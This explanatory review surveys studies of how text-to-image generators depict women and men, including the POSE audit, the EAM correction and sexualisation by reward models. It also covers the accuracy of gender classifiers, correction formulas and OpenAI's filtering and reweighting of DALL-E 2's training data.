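*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 with prompts in sets of three, such as "A person playing an instrument", "A man playing an instrument" and "A woman playing an instrument". The three pictures in a set started from the same random noise, so only the gender word could make them differ. Most prompts came from four collections of captioned photographs, and ChatGPT wrote the rest, which were about professions. Each version generated about 234,000 pictures.

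The team then measured how close each neutral prompt was to its feminine and masculine versions at several stages. A score of 1 means identical. These are the results for one caption collection:

| What they compared | 1.4: neutral and feminine | 1.4: neutral and masculine | 2.0: neutral and feminine | 2.0: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder's numbers | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
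| Result of noise removal | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Structure of the finished picture | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.571 |
| Objects in the picture | 0.379 | 0.414 | 0.382 | 0.425 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine prompt than to the feminine one at every stage, in all three versions and all five sets of prompts, though the gaps were small. In a further test with one caption and 1,000 different starting points, the similarity in objects to the neutral prompt was 0.773 for masculine prompts and 0.733 for feminine ones.

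Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias begins in the text encoder and carries through to the image. The order of the stages fits this, but a gap of 0.002 in version 2.0's text encoder is weak evidence of a cause. The later gaps may also partly reflect how often neutral prompts produce men. If "a person" usually produces a man, the image will resemble the one for "a man" simply because both show men.

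Layouts also changed. In version 1.4, changing a neutral prompt to a feminine one altered 42.6% of the picture, and changing it to a masculine one altered 39.3%. The study did not test how much changing an unrelated word alters a picture, so it is unclear how much of this effect is specific to gender.

### Objects the prompt does not mention

Wu and colleagues used a detection program to list the objects in each picture, then scored each object from 0 (only in pictures from feminine prompts) to 1 (only in pictures from masculine prompts). For version 2.0 and one collection of captions, bow ties scored 1 and bikinis 0.01. Differences in clothing are unsurprising, and the researchers do not treat every difference as a problem. Other scores are closer to social stereotypes. "Family" scored 0.11, so it appeared about eight times as often with women as with men. "Child" scored 0.31, "salad" 0.22,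 and "baseball team" 0.91.

The differences were mainly in details the prompt did not specify. If a prompt asks for women having a picnic in a park, the model has to add the basket, the blanket and the grass. Such objects differed significantly by gender in every collection, while objects named in the prompt mostly did not. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name the objects they want, but did not test how much this helps.

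Scores for single objects are less reliable than the overall pattern because some are based on only a few dozen appearances. In one collection, "cocktail dress" scored 1, meaning the program found it only in pictures from masculine prompts, which was probably a detection error. A human check of 100 pictures covered only the nouns in the prompts, not objects the model added. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), an extended version of the study, found similar scores for clothing across several collections, such as 0.96 to 0.98 for suits.

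This method records which objects are present but not what the person does with them. A man operating a lathe and a woman standing beside one would get the same result.

### How the POSE audit works

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use the term "depiction bias" for a difference in how a model shows women and men. Their audit, POSE, looks for such differences without a predefined list. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ on 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the US) to hairdressers (92.1%). They used paired prompts for a realistic photograph of a man or a woman working in the job, and generated both images in each pair from the same initial noise.

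Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that can describe pictures, answered questions about each person's activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and nearby objects. The team told it to write "the person" and never mention gender. A program grouped similar phrases into concepts such as "holding a tool", producing 533 to 599 concepts per generator. The team fixed this list before comparing women with men, so a gap between them could not influence the choice of concepts. Gemini then answered yes or no on whether each concept applied to each picture.

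The structural score is one of the audit's two main figures. It uses activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects to measure how much more the woman in a pair fits the generator's usual way of showing women than the man does. Zero means no difference, and the unit is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs.

The role-specific gap is the difference between how women and men are depicted in a job minus the difference when the prompt names no job. For example, if women smile 30 percentage points more often than men when the prompt names no job and 35 points more often when they are depicted as engineers, the role-specific gap for smiling is 5 points.

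### Men at work and women posing

In images from all four generators, women were less likely than men to be doing a task or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle or posing. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a judge's gavel. The structural score was above zero for all 20 occupations in every generator, and clearly above chance for 12 to 19 of them, depending on the generator. In PixArt-Σ's images, the man was the one doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations.

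The gap tended to be larger in jobs with few women (correlations of about −0.4 to −0.65). The jobs with the largest gaps varied between generators, so an audit of one generator doesn't reliably predict the results for another. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator.

The direction of these differences is better established than their size. The study used AI models instead of human labelers, and their results differed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures showed women doing a task 19 percentage points less often than men, while Gemini's answers to the same questions showed a gap of only 6 points.

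Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the posture gap appears only when the prompt names a job. This is partly true by definition for working and posing, because the person in a plain portrait has no task to perform. The result for head position is more informative, since that gap could have appeared in portraits but did not.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated 768 portraits of women and men with SDXL and two commercial systems, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1. POSE did not cover commercial systems. Overall, the women smiled more strongly, tilted their heads further to the side and had less prominent faces relative to their bodies. The team had planned to record only whether each person smiled, but everyone in DALL-E 3's pictures did and almost nobody in Midjourney's did. They found the difference in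 smiling by measuring the curve of the lips instead.

### Two attempts to correct the difference

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether Fair Diffusion, the method for balancing the numbers of women and men, could correct depiction as well. For each job, they gave it four concepts that POSE had found and used them to steer women and men away from their stereotypes. They compared it with their own method, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM):

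| Model | Structural score, uncorrected | With Fair Diffusion | With EAM | Role-specific gap left by Fair Diffusion | Role-specific gap left by EAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 129% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 71% | 28% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 105% | 42% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 88% | 40% |

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion has the best structural score but leaves a larger role-specific gap than no correction. It often reversed the stereotype, showing the woman mopping the floor while the man stood and posed. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the structural score but not in the role-specific figure. Fair Diffusion was originally meant to change who appears in an image, and this test went beyond that purpose, so the results are not evidence that it fails at it.

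A simpler remedy, adding an instruction to the prompt, removed only 14% to 18% of the role-specific gap.

EAM relies on diffusion models settling a picture's layout early. In three of the four models, the difference in layout between the man's and the woman's picture reached 80% of its final size within about 12% of the steps. In the early steps, EAM therefore makes one estimate for "man" and one for "woman" and follows their average, then switches to the gender the user requested. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, it averages for the first 10 of 28 steps. When generation started with a neutral prompt instead, the requested gender appeared in only 89% to 91% of pictures, compared with 95% to 100% for EAM.

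EAM needs about 1.2 times the computation. It did not make the pictures match their prompts less well or make the jobs harder to recognise, but it had other costs:

- Men appeared at work 2 to 6 points less often, while women did so 3 to 10 points more often. In some pairs both people ended up posing.
- Perceived skin tone changed in about half of the pairs.
- Claude could not tell the gender of 21% of the women in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, up from 13%.
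- Women wore jewellery slightly more often.

Differences in expression and clothing form later in the process, and EAM reduced them by only 13% to 28%. The age gap fell by 29% to 40%.

### Sexualised pictures

Some sexualisation may come from reward models, which are programs that score how good a picture looks or how well it matches its prompt. Developers use them to select pictures and to adjust generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reward models with everyday prompts that named a gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone".

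Three fast generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) each made a picture. A program then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score, while the prompt and generator stayed the same. The team compared the pictures from before and after these adjustments, using a classifier for sexual content and a measure of how much of the person was bare skin.

The largest increases came from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. The share of pictures flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

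Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that optimising for PickScore can sexualise pictures of women. It does not show how often ordinary users get such pictures, because the team did not test generators that developers had already adjusted with PickScore.

Evidence on whether ordinary prompts produce more sexualised images of women than of men is mixed. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Women had more bare skin around the neck, shoulders and chest than men, and a detector flagged them as sexual more often, although the team warns that such detectors may be biased against women. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), however, human raters judged women from neutrally worded prompts to be less sexualised than other groups. Negatively worded prompts raised the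 sexualisation ratings for both genders.

The differences can be much more extreme in models adapted by users. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) gave the prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a model-sharing site. Most of the women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The test used a single random starting point, so its results illustrate the problem but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

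### The missing training baseline

Amplification in depiction would mean that women and men differ more in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. For example, if 45% of women and 25% of men pose in the training pictures of mechanics, and 60% of women and 20% of men pose in the generated ones, the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 40.

To calculate this, researchers would need training pictures that match the prompts, and would have to label both these and the generated pictures for pose, activity and objects as well as gender. No published study appears to have built such a baseline. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, compared only the shares of women and men.

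Researchers would also have to choose the training images differently, because images generated from prompts that name a gender should be compared with training images whose captions name it too. A sample of 500 mechanics like the one Seshadri and colleagues used would contain only about 60 women whose captions reveal their gender. With so few, chance could shift the share of women who pose by up to 13 percentage points, so researchers would need much larger samples.

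The closest existing data come from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), for which Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had people label 35,347 individuals in Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures. Among women, 42.8% were posing and 5.1% were doing sports, compared with 21% and 26.9% of men. A generator that merely reproduced such pictures would also show women posing more often than men. However, the labels do not identify occupations, and Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection.

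Girrbach and colleagues generated descriptions of people in LAION-400M that often mention clothing, posture and setting, so they could provide a much larger baseline. But many also state the person's gender, so the program that wrote them may have added its own stereotypes. A fair comparison would probably require new descriptions that leave gender out, as POSE does.

Even without a baseline, there is some evidence that the training data are not the only cause. Raising guidance in FLUX.1-dev from 2.5 to 5.0 increased the structural score from 0.41 to 0.60 with the same model and training data.

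## How accurate the measurements are

Most of the studies above used a program, not people, to decide whether each picture shows a woman or a man. These programs are usually right, but even a small error rate changes the measured share of women, especially when one gender is rare. The resulting errors are usually too small to overturn the finding that a generator shows engineers mostly as men, but they can be as large as the amplification researchers are trying to detect. The rules for discarding unclear pictures can cause even larger errors.

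### Why 95% accuracy can mislead

Suppose a gender classifier labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly, and 20 out of 100 pictures show women. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 women, but it also labels 4 of the 80 men as women, so the measured share of women is 23%.

| True share of women | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% |

If a classifier mislabels women and men at the same rate, its errors move the measured share of women towards 50%, so the most lopsided occupations look more balanced than they are. For example, if the error rate is 5% and women make up 5% of the people in the images, the classifier will report 9.5% women, and half of the people it labels as women will be men.

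*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited nine widely used generators with a gender classifier whose reported precision was above 95%. Precision is the percentage of pictures given a label that were labelled correctly. It depends on the mix of men and women in the pictures, so a figure from a balanced test set does not apply to a set dominated by one gender, such as pictures of plumbers.

### Correcting the measured share

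An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards to the true share, p:

p = (observed − false rate) / (true rate − false rate)

Here, "observed" is the measured share of women, the true rate is the percentage of women that the classifier labels as women, and the false rate is the percentage of men that it labels as women. In the example above, p is (23 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 18 / 90, or 20%. This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

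If the true rate and the false rate are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero and greatly magnifies chance errors. If they are equal, the labels contain no information about gender and the formula has no answer.

It also fails when the observed share is below the assumed false rate. In Balestri's audit, the classifier DeepFace labelled only 0.8% of the people in one set of GPT Image 1.5's pictures as women. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested DeepFace separately and found that it labelled gender correctly for 93% of generated faces. Correcting the 0.8% with a true rate of 93% and a false rate of 7% would give a share of about −7%, which is impossible, so DeepFace must have mislabelled far fewer than 7% of the men in Balestri's pictures.

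*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI programs that check the work of other AI programs, describes a more extreme case. In a set where people had confirmed 23 faults, the checking program flagged none, so the formula could only return zero or a negative number.

### The CLEAM study

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured how far such errors distort results for real generators. They hired online workers to label the gender of about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They compared these labels with the classifiers' results before and after applying their correction, CLEAM, which uses the formula above and adds a margin for chance.

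For Stable Diffusion, they used CLIP as the classifier and four prompts that began "A photo with the face of":

| End of the prompt | Women, human labels | Women, CLIP | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Teo and colleagues report a relative error of 9.14% for the first prompt. They calculate it by dividing the actual difference, 1.7 percentage points, by the 18.6% share of women. Dividing by the share of men instead would give about 2%.

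The errors were larger for StyleGAN2. According to the human labels, 64.2% of its faces were women, but a classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% measured 61.0%, and one with an accuracy of 86% measured 53.2%. The correction raised the classifiers' figures to 63.8% and 63.6%.

Teo and colleagues argue that these errors cast doubt on earlier methods for reducing bias, since some of the reported improvements were below 1% in relative terms. That argument is too strong for comparisons that use the same classifier before and after a change, because both measurements then share much of the error. For example, in their re-analysis of one method, the share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0% without the correction and from 73.8% to 69.0% with it. The correction raised each share by about a point but barely changed the improvement, which was 4.7 points without it and 4.8 with it.

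### Seven detectors compared with human labels

CLEAM corrects wrong labels, but an audit must also decide which pictures to label. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both steps together by comparing seven "detectors", or complete procedures for filtering pictures and labelling gender.

The researchers generated 6,000 pictures with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, 20 per model for each of 100 prompts. The prompts covered professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places, and each asked for "one real person". Two people labelled every picture independently, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), and then discussed their differences. They set aside 12.5% of the pictures as unusable because the pictures showed nobody, several people or a person whose gender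 they could not judge. They also counted a picture as unusable if they could not agree on its label.

Lyu and colleagues scored each model by taking the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, dividing it by their total, and averaging the results across prompts. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 1 means only one gender for each prompt. The scores based on human labels were 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike.

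The last column of the table shows each detector's relative error for the three models, in that order:

| Detector | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Usable pictures kept | Unusable pictures removed | Error in the bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | −8.8%, −4.0%, −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 94.3% | 99.7% | 19.1% | 98.1% | +9.0%, +8.8%, +27.0% |
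| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.4% | 96.5% | 66.2% | 45.1% | +8.1%, +4.7%, +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | 63.7% | 38.3% | +5.9%, +3.4%, +4.9% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% | +2.1%, no result, −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 15.0% | +0.9%, −1.9%, −2.9% |
| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 71.6% | +1.5%, −0.6%, −5.6% |

CLIP-Prob, the method that Seshadri and colleagues used, keeps only pictures that CLIP labels with high confidence. It labelled gender most accurately, yet its bias scores were the furthest from the human ones because it discarded 81% of the usable pictures.

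That left about three pictures per prompt, which inflates this kind of score. Three pictures cannot split evenly between genders, and even a generator with no gender preference would average 0.5. The small batches may therefore explain part of CLIP-Prob's overestimate. The filter probably discarded a smaller share of pictures in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, because two of their four prompts asked for a face or a portrait.

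Plain CLIP labels every picture as showing a woman or a man, even if it shows an empty room, and these meaningless labels affect the score.

MiVOLO's scores for whole models were within 3% of the human ones, but it was less accurate on individual prompts. For Dreamlike, its estimates of the share of women were off by an average of roughly 10 percentage points per prompt, and errors in opposite directions cancelled in the overall score. FairFace's average error per prompt was about 3 to 5 points. Lyu and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors measures bias accurately, which seems harsh for FairFace, given its errors of 1.5% or less for two of the three models.

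All seven detectors labelled men more accurately than women. With Face++'s error rates, an even split would appear as 39% women, and pictures of nurses that were 90% women would appear as about 70% women. A classifier can therefore undercount women, and the error is largest in occupations where most pictures show women.

Even errors of this size would not change the main result of many audits. Using DeepFace, Gupta and Brown measured a 76.4% share of men across four versions of Stable Diffusion. One of the two researchers checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If DeepFace misclassified women as often as Face++ did in the other study, the corrected share of men would still be 71%.

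### A detector with better filters

Lyu and colleagues then combined the most useful parts of the existing detectors into a new one, CLIP-Enhance. It first removes pictures without a clear face and pictures in which the second-largest person takes up more than half as much space as the largest. It then crops each remaining picture to the main person and uses CLIP to label that person's gender.

CLIP-Enhance kept 97.5% of the usable pictures and removed 82.9% of the unusable ones. It labelled 92.4% of women and 99.0% of men correctly, and its bias scores were within 0.5% to 1.2% of the human ones. For individual prompts, its estimate of the share of women was off by an average of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

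These results are promising but probably overstate the detector's accuracy somewhat, because the team tested it on the same 6,000 pictures that had guided its design. The test also makes every detector look more accurate than it would be on all pictures, because it leaves out most of the people whose gender the labellers found hard to judge.

### Error rates from the wrong pictures

The two studies found opposite patterns of error for CLIP. Teo and colleagues found that it correctly labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in real celebrity portraits. Its accuracy was similar on the faces they generated with Stable Diffusion. CLIP made most of its errors on women in the pictures that Lyu and colleagues generated, which were not limited to faces. The teams also used different versions of CLIP, and Teo and colleagues converted their pictures to greyscale first.

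Correcting a measurement with error rates from the wrong kind of picture can make it less accurate. With the error rates Lyu and colleagues found, a true share of 25% women would appear as 24.5%. Correcting this with the rates from the celebrity portraits would give 22.6%, increasing the error from 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

Tests on easy pictures carry the same risk. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, FairFace and CLIP labelled more than 99% of faces correctly. But the prompts in that test stated each person's gender, as in "a group of three Black women", which probably produces fewer ambiguous faces than gender-neutral prompts do.

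Having people label a random sample of the audit's own pictures is safer. Suppose a classifier labels 23% of 2,000 pictures as women. People then label a random 300 of the 2,000 pictures and find a share of women 3 points lower than the classifier found in the same 300. Subtracting 3 points from the full result gives a corrected estimate of 20%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses to correct a classifier of social media posts. That study calculates a separate correction for each political camp because the classifier's errors may differ between them. An image audit could calculate a separate correction for each group of occupations.

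### How discarded pictures change the share

Correcting for wrong labels cannot fix a bias in which pictures are counted. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures show women and the other 70 show men. If a confidence filter keeps half of the women and 80% of the men, 15 women and 56 men remain, and the measured share of women falls from 30% to 21% even if every remaining label is correct. This could happen if the classifier is less sure about women with short hair or in work clothes.

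Rules about faces can have similar effects. If many male welders in a set of pictures wear masks and the female welders do not, requiring a clear face will raise the share of women. Excluding images with several people removes pictures of teachers with their classes and nurses with patients, and the remaining portraits may have a different gender mix.

The number of discarded pictures gives a rough limit on how much discarding them could change the measured share of women. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 68.8% of SDXL's pictures showed men, 12.9% showed women and 18.3% were unusable. Women made up 15.8% of the usable pictures, but would have made up 31.2% of all the pictures if every unusable one had shown one woman. The real uncertainty is much smaller, since some of the unusable pictures showed nobody, but readers can judge it only if auditors report how many pictures they discarded.

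Applying the same filter to training and generated pictures, as Seshadri and colleagues did, does not guarantee a fair comparison. If women make up 30% of both sets, but the filter lowers their share to 21% in the untidy web photographs used for training and leaves it at 30% in the clean generated portraits, the model will seem to have reduced the imbalance by raising women's share 9 points.

### When the classifier and the generator both use CLIP

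Seshadri and colleagues labelled gender with CLIP, which also encodes the prompts for the generators they tested. They chose it because earlier work had found that its gender labels matched human labels and were more than 95% accurate across racial groups.

Stereotypes in CLIP can distort these labels, as well as the scores that Mandal and colleagues calculated with it. If hard hats led CLIP to label two in ten female engineers as men and it made no errors with men, a true share of 10% women would appear as 8%, and the imbalance would look larger than it is. Correcting for average error rates would not solve this, because the errors would differ between occupations.

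Both detector studies report CLIP's accuracy by gender but not by occupation, so how serious this problem is remains unknown. Cropping out the background should help, as should adding a second classifier that does not use CLIP, although two classifiers trained on similar photographs can still make the same mistakes.

CLIP is much less reliable for some traits than it is for gender. In *EquiSteer* (2026), which tests a method for balancing the people in generated pictures, CLIP detected glasses on 9.8% of SDXL's doctors, while a program that answers questions about pictures detected them on 88.1% of the same doctors. The study attributes the difference to CLIP's tendency to choose the more general description, "a photo of a person". Accuracy can also differ between women and men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that its attractiveness classifier was wrong for 23% of female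 faces and 9% of male ones. Studies of how generators depict women and men therefore need a separate accuracy check for each trait.

### Errors in an amplification score

An amplification score compares two measured shares, so errors that affect both partly cancel. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the relationship for any comparison between generated samples and an archive. In terms of the generated share G and the training share T, it becomes:

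measured G − measured T = (true rate − false rate) × (G − T)

For the engineers, T is 25% and G is 10%. If the classifier mislabels 5% of each gender, it measures these shares as 27.5% and 14%. The shares are off by 2.5 and 4 points, but amplification falls only from 15 points to 13.5. An audit with a tolerance of 14 points would still wrongly pass the model, which is why *Beyond survivorship bias* warns against ignoring classifier errors when testing whether a gap is below a limit.

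This works only if the error rates are the same for both sets of pictures. Suppose that women make up 10% of both, so the model has reproduced the training mix exactly. If the classifier makes 5% errors on the training photographs but only 1% on the generated pictures, it labels 14% of the first set and 10.8% of the second as women. The score would then show 3.2 points of amplification when there is none. For comparison, Seshadri and colleagues' figure for matched, gender-neutral captions is 4.35 points. If the error rates were swapped, the score would show a reduction of 3.2 points.

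Some evidence suggests that classifiers identify gender more accurately in generated pictures than in real photographs. *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, reports that BLIP-2 was 82.4% accurate on the real photographs in Adience but matched a human's labels for 99.2% of generated pictures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human skipped generated pictures in which gender was unclear. Teo and colleagues, by contrast, found similar accuracy on real and generated faces, but their real faces were polished celebrity portraits.

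Photographs from the web are more varied than such portraits. None of these studies measured a classifier's errors on both LAION's photographs and Stable Diffusion's pictures, so it is unclear how much of the measured amplification comes from the classifier's errors. Researchers could have people label a random sample from each set, then use those labels to correct each set's gender shares before comparing them.

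## What developers tested and published before release

Before release, a developer can run tests that outsiders can't, because it has the training data. It can train two versions of a model that differ in one way and compare their images. In 2022, OpenAI ran such a test and found that filtering sexual and violent images out of the training data had made almost all the CEOs in its model's images male.

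The company adjusted its training data to undo the effect. Since then it has mostly tried to change what users receive rather than what the model learns. In 2025 it published gender figures for DALL-E 3 and the system that followed it, but two of its system cards from 2026 contain no measure of how often women appear. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release.)

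### A safety filter that changed the gender mix

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. Before training, it wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content so that the model would not learn to produce them. According to its post about this work, OpenAI built a classifier for each category, starting with a few hundred examples and then having people label pictures that were hard for it to classify.

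The team set the classifiers to catch nearly everything unwanted, even if they also removed many harmless pictures. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget something it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

To check the filters, the team trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI diffusion model, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The version trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

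In effect, this was a deviation audit with the unfiltered model as its reference. The two versions differed only in their data, so the filters are the likely cause of the result. The evidence for the size of the effect is weak, because OpenAI gives no image counts and describes only one prompt, "a ceo". Two training runs can also differ slightly by chance.

OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters might remove more pictures of women than of men. Women may appear in sexual contexts more often in the data, and the classifiers may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often. For example, if 6% of the pictures of women and 2% of those of men were sexual or violent, and the filters removed all of these plus harmless pictures amounting to another 8% and 4%, they would remove 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men. Perfect classifiers would still remove 6% and 2%, so the difference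 would be smaller but would remain.

### Why the keyword counts don't explain the CEOs

The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so the team could check the captions for side effects. It counted how often words such as "woman", "parent" and "kid" appeared before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes on the company's computers. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

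OpenAI treats these counts as confirmation of what it had seen in GLIDE's pictures. They do confirm the direction, but the change is very small. If the two words were equally common at the start, 86 of every 100 uses of "woman" and 94 of every 100 uses of "man" would remain, and the share of women would be 86 / (86 + 94), or 47.8%. The same cuts have a similarly small effect from other starting points:

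| Women before filtering | Women after filtering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.8% |
| 30% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 9.2% |

A shift of about 2 points cannot turn a male majority into a nearly all-male set of images. Suppose 30% of the CEOs generated by the unfiltered model were women, compared with 3% for the filtered model. If each model reproduced the gender proportions in its training data, the filters would have had to remove about 93% of the images of female CEOs and 6% of those of male CEOs.

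One possible explanation is that the filters removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, and that guidance then exaggerated the difference. Under the rough formula for guidance, a filter that removed the same proportion of women everywhere would have no extra effect on CEOs, because women would become rarer by the same factor among CEOs and among people in general. But if the filters halved the ratio of women to men among CEOs and lowered the overall ratio by only the 8.5% that the keyword counts imply, the share of women among the generated CEOs would fall from 30% to about 6% at w = 2. OpenAI reports neither the guidance setting nor a count for captions that mention CEOs, so this explanation remains untested.

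Keyword counts also miss pictures whose captions don't reveal gender, and these matter most for a gender-neutral prompt. Removing a picture of a woman captioned only "our new CEO" doesn't change the count of the word "woman".

Counting keywords is an easy way to flag a possible problem, but it is a poor measure of harm. A caption audit that allowed a deviation of 5 points from an even split would have passed the filtered data, at 47.8%, yet the model trained on that data produced hardly any images of female CEOs.

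### Reweighting the pictures that remained

To correct the filters' side effect without putting the removed pictures back, the team gave more weight to the kinds of pictures the filters had disproportionately removed. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, dogs make up a third of what remains. Doubling the training error for every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

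Nobody had to list the affected groups in the real dataset. The team trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and had it estimate which dataset each picture came from. The weight of a picture was

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the chance that it came from the filtered one is 20%, so the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of pictures from each dataset, this ratio estimates how much more common such pictures were before filtering. If the filters hardly affected pictures of a certain kind, the classifier gives each dataset a chance of about 50%, and the weight is about 1.

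This method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. Every picture left in the training data has passed the filters, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight, about 0.95, and correct nothing. The team therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filters' exact rules. The correction depends on what CLIP distinguishes. If the classifier doesn't detect that the filters removed more female executives than male ones, it won't give extra weight to the remaining pictures of female executives.

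The team then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. Its pictures for the prompts that had revealed the problem became much more like the unfiltered model's. When the team gave each caption the same weight as its picture, the change in frequency also shrank for most of the keywords it checked.

The post gives the old reductions for "man" and "woman" as 14% and 6%, which is the wrong way round, since the 14% belonged to "woman". It gives the new reductions as 1% and −1%, and these are probably swapped too, which would mean 1% fewer uses of "woman" and 1% more of "man". The mistake hardly matters, because if the two words started out equally common, "woman" would make up 49.5% of their combined uses with the figures corrected and 50.5% as printed.

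This is good evidence that reweighting repaired the average balance of words in the captions. The evidence about images is weaker, since OpenAI again gives no counts. The team aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already produced more images of male CEOs than female ones. It did not try to address bias in the original data.

The team also deleted near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, to stop the model from copying its training data. This step removed far more pictures than the filters did. The team again trained two models, with and without the step, but the published comparison covers picture quality and copying, not gender. Near-duplicates could easily be spread unevenly between women and men. For example, if many websites used the same few stock photographs of female engineers, while most photographs of male engineers were unique,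 deleting duplicates would lower the share of women among engineers.

### The 2022 change to prompts about people

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a system-level technique for DALL-E 2 intended to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". For gender, the target means roughly half women, which is a very different reference point from the unfiltered training data.

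The announcement contains one test result. After the change, users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI does not report how many users took part, what they saw or how many had said so before the change. If the figure means 12 times the original percentage, that percentage was at most about 8%, because the new one cannot exceed 100%. The rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

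The result also doesn't show whether the share of women changed, because ten male firefighters from several ethnic groups could count as people of diverse backgrounds.

### Testing the prompt instead of the picture

DALL-E 3 followed in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI had relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for particular kinds of content, such as graphic sexualisation. The card reports that this left more pictures for training and reduced the model's bias against producing women, whose pictures the old filters had removed disproportionately often. It includes no counts for this change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

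The company also gave an early version to a small number of users. The people in the images these users generated tended to be white, young and female. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites the user's request as a more detailed prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it. OpenAI responded to the trial by changing the instructions for this rewriting. When a user asked for "A portrait of a veterinarian", for example, ChatGPT then described a wider variety of veterinarians.

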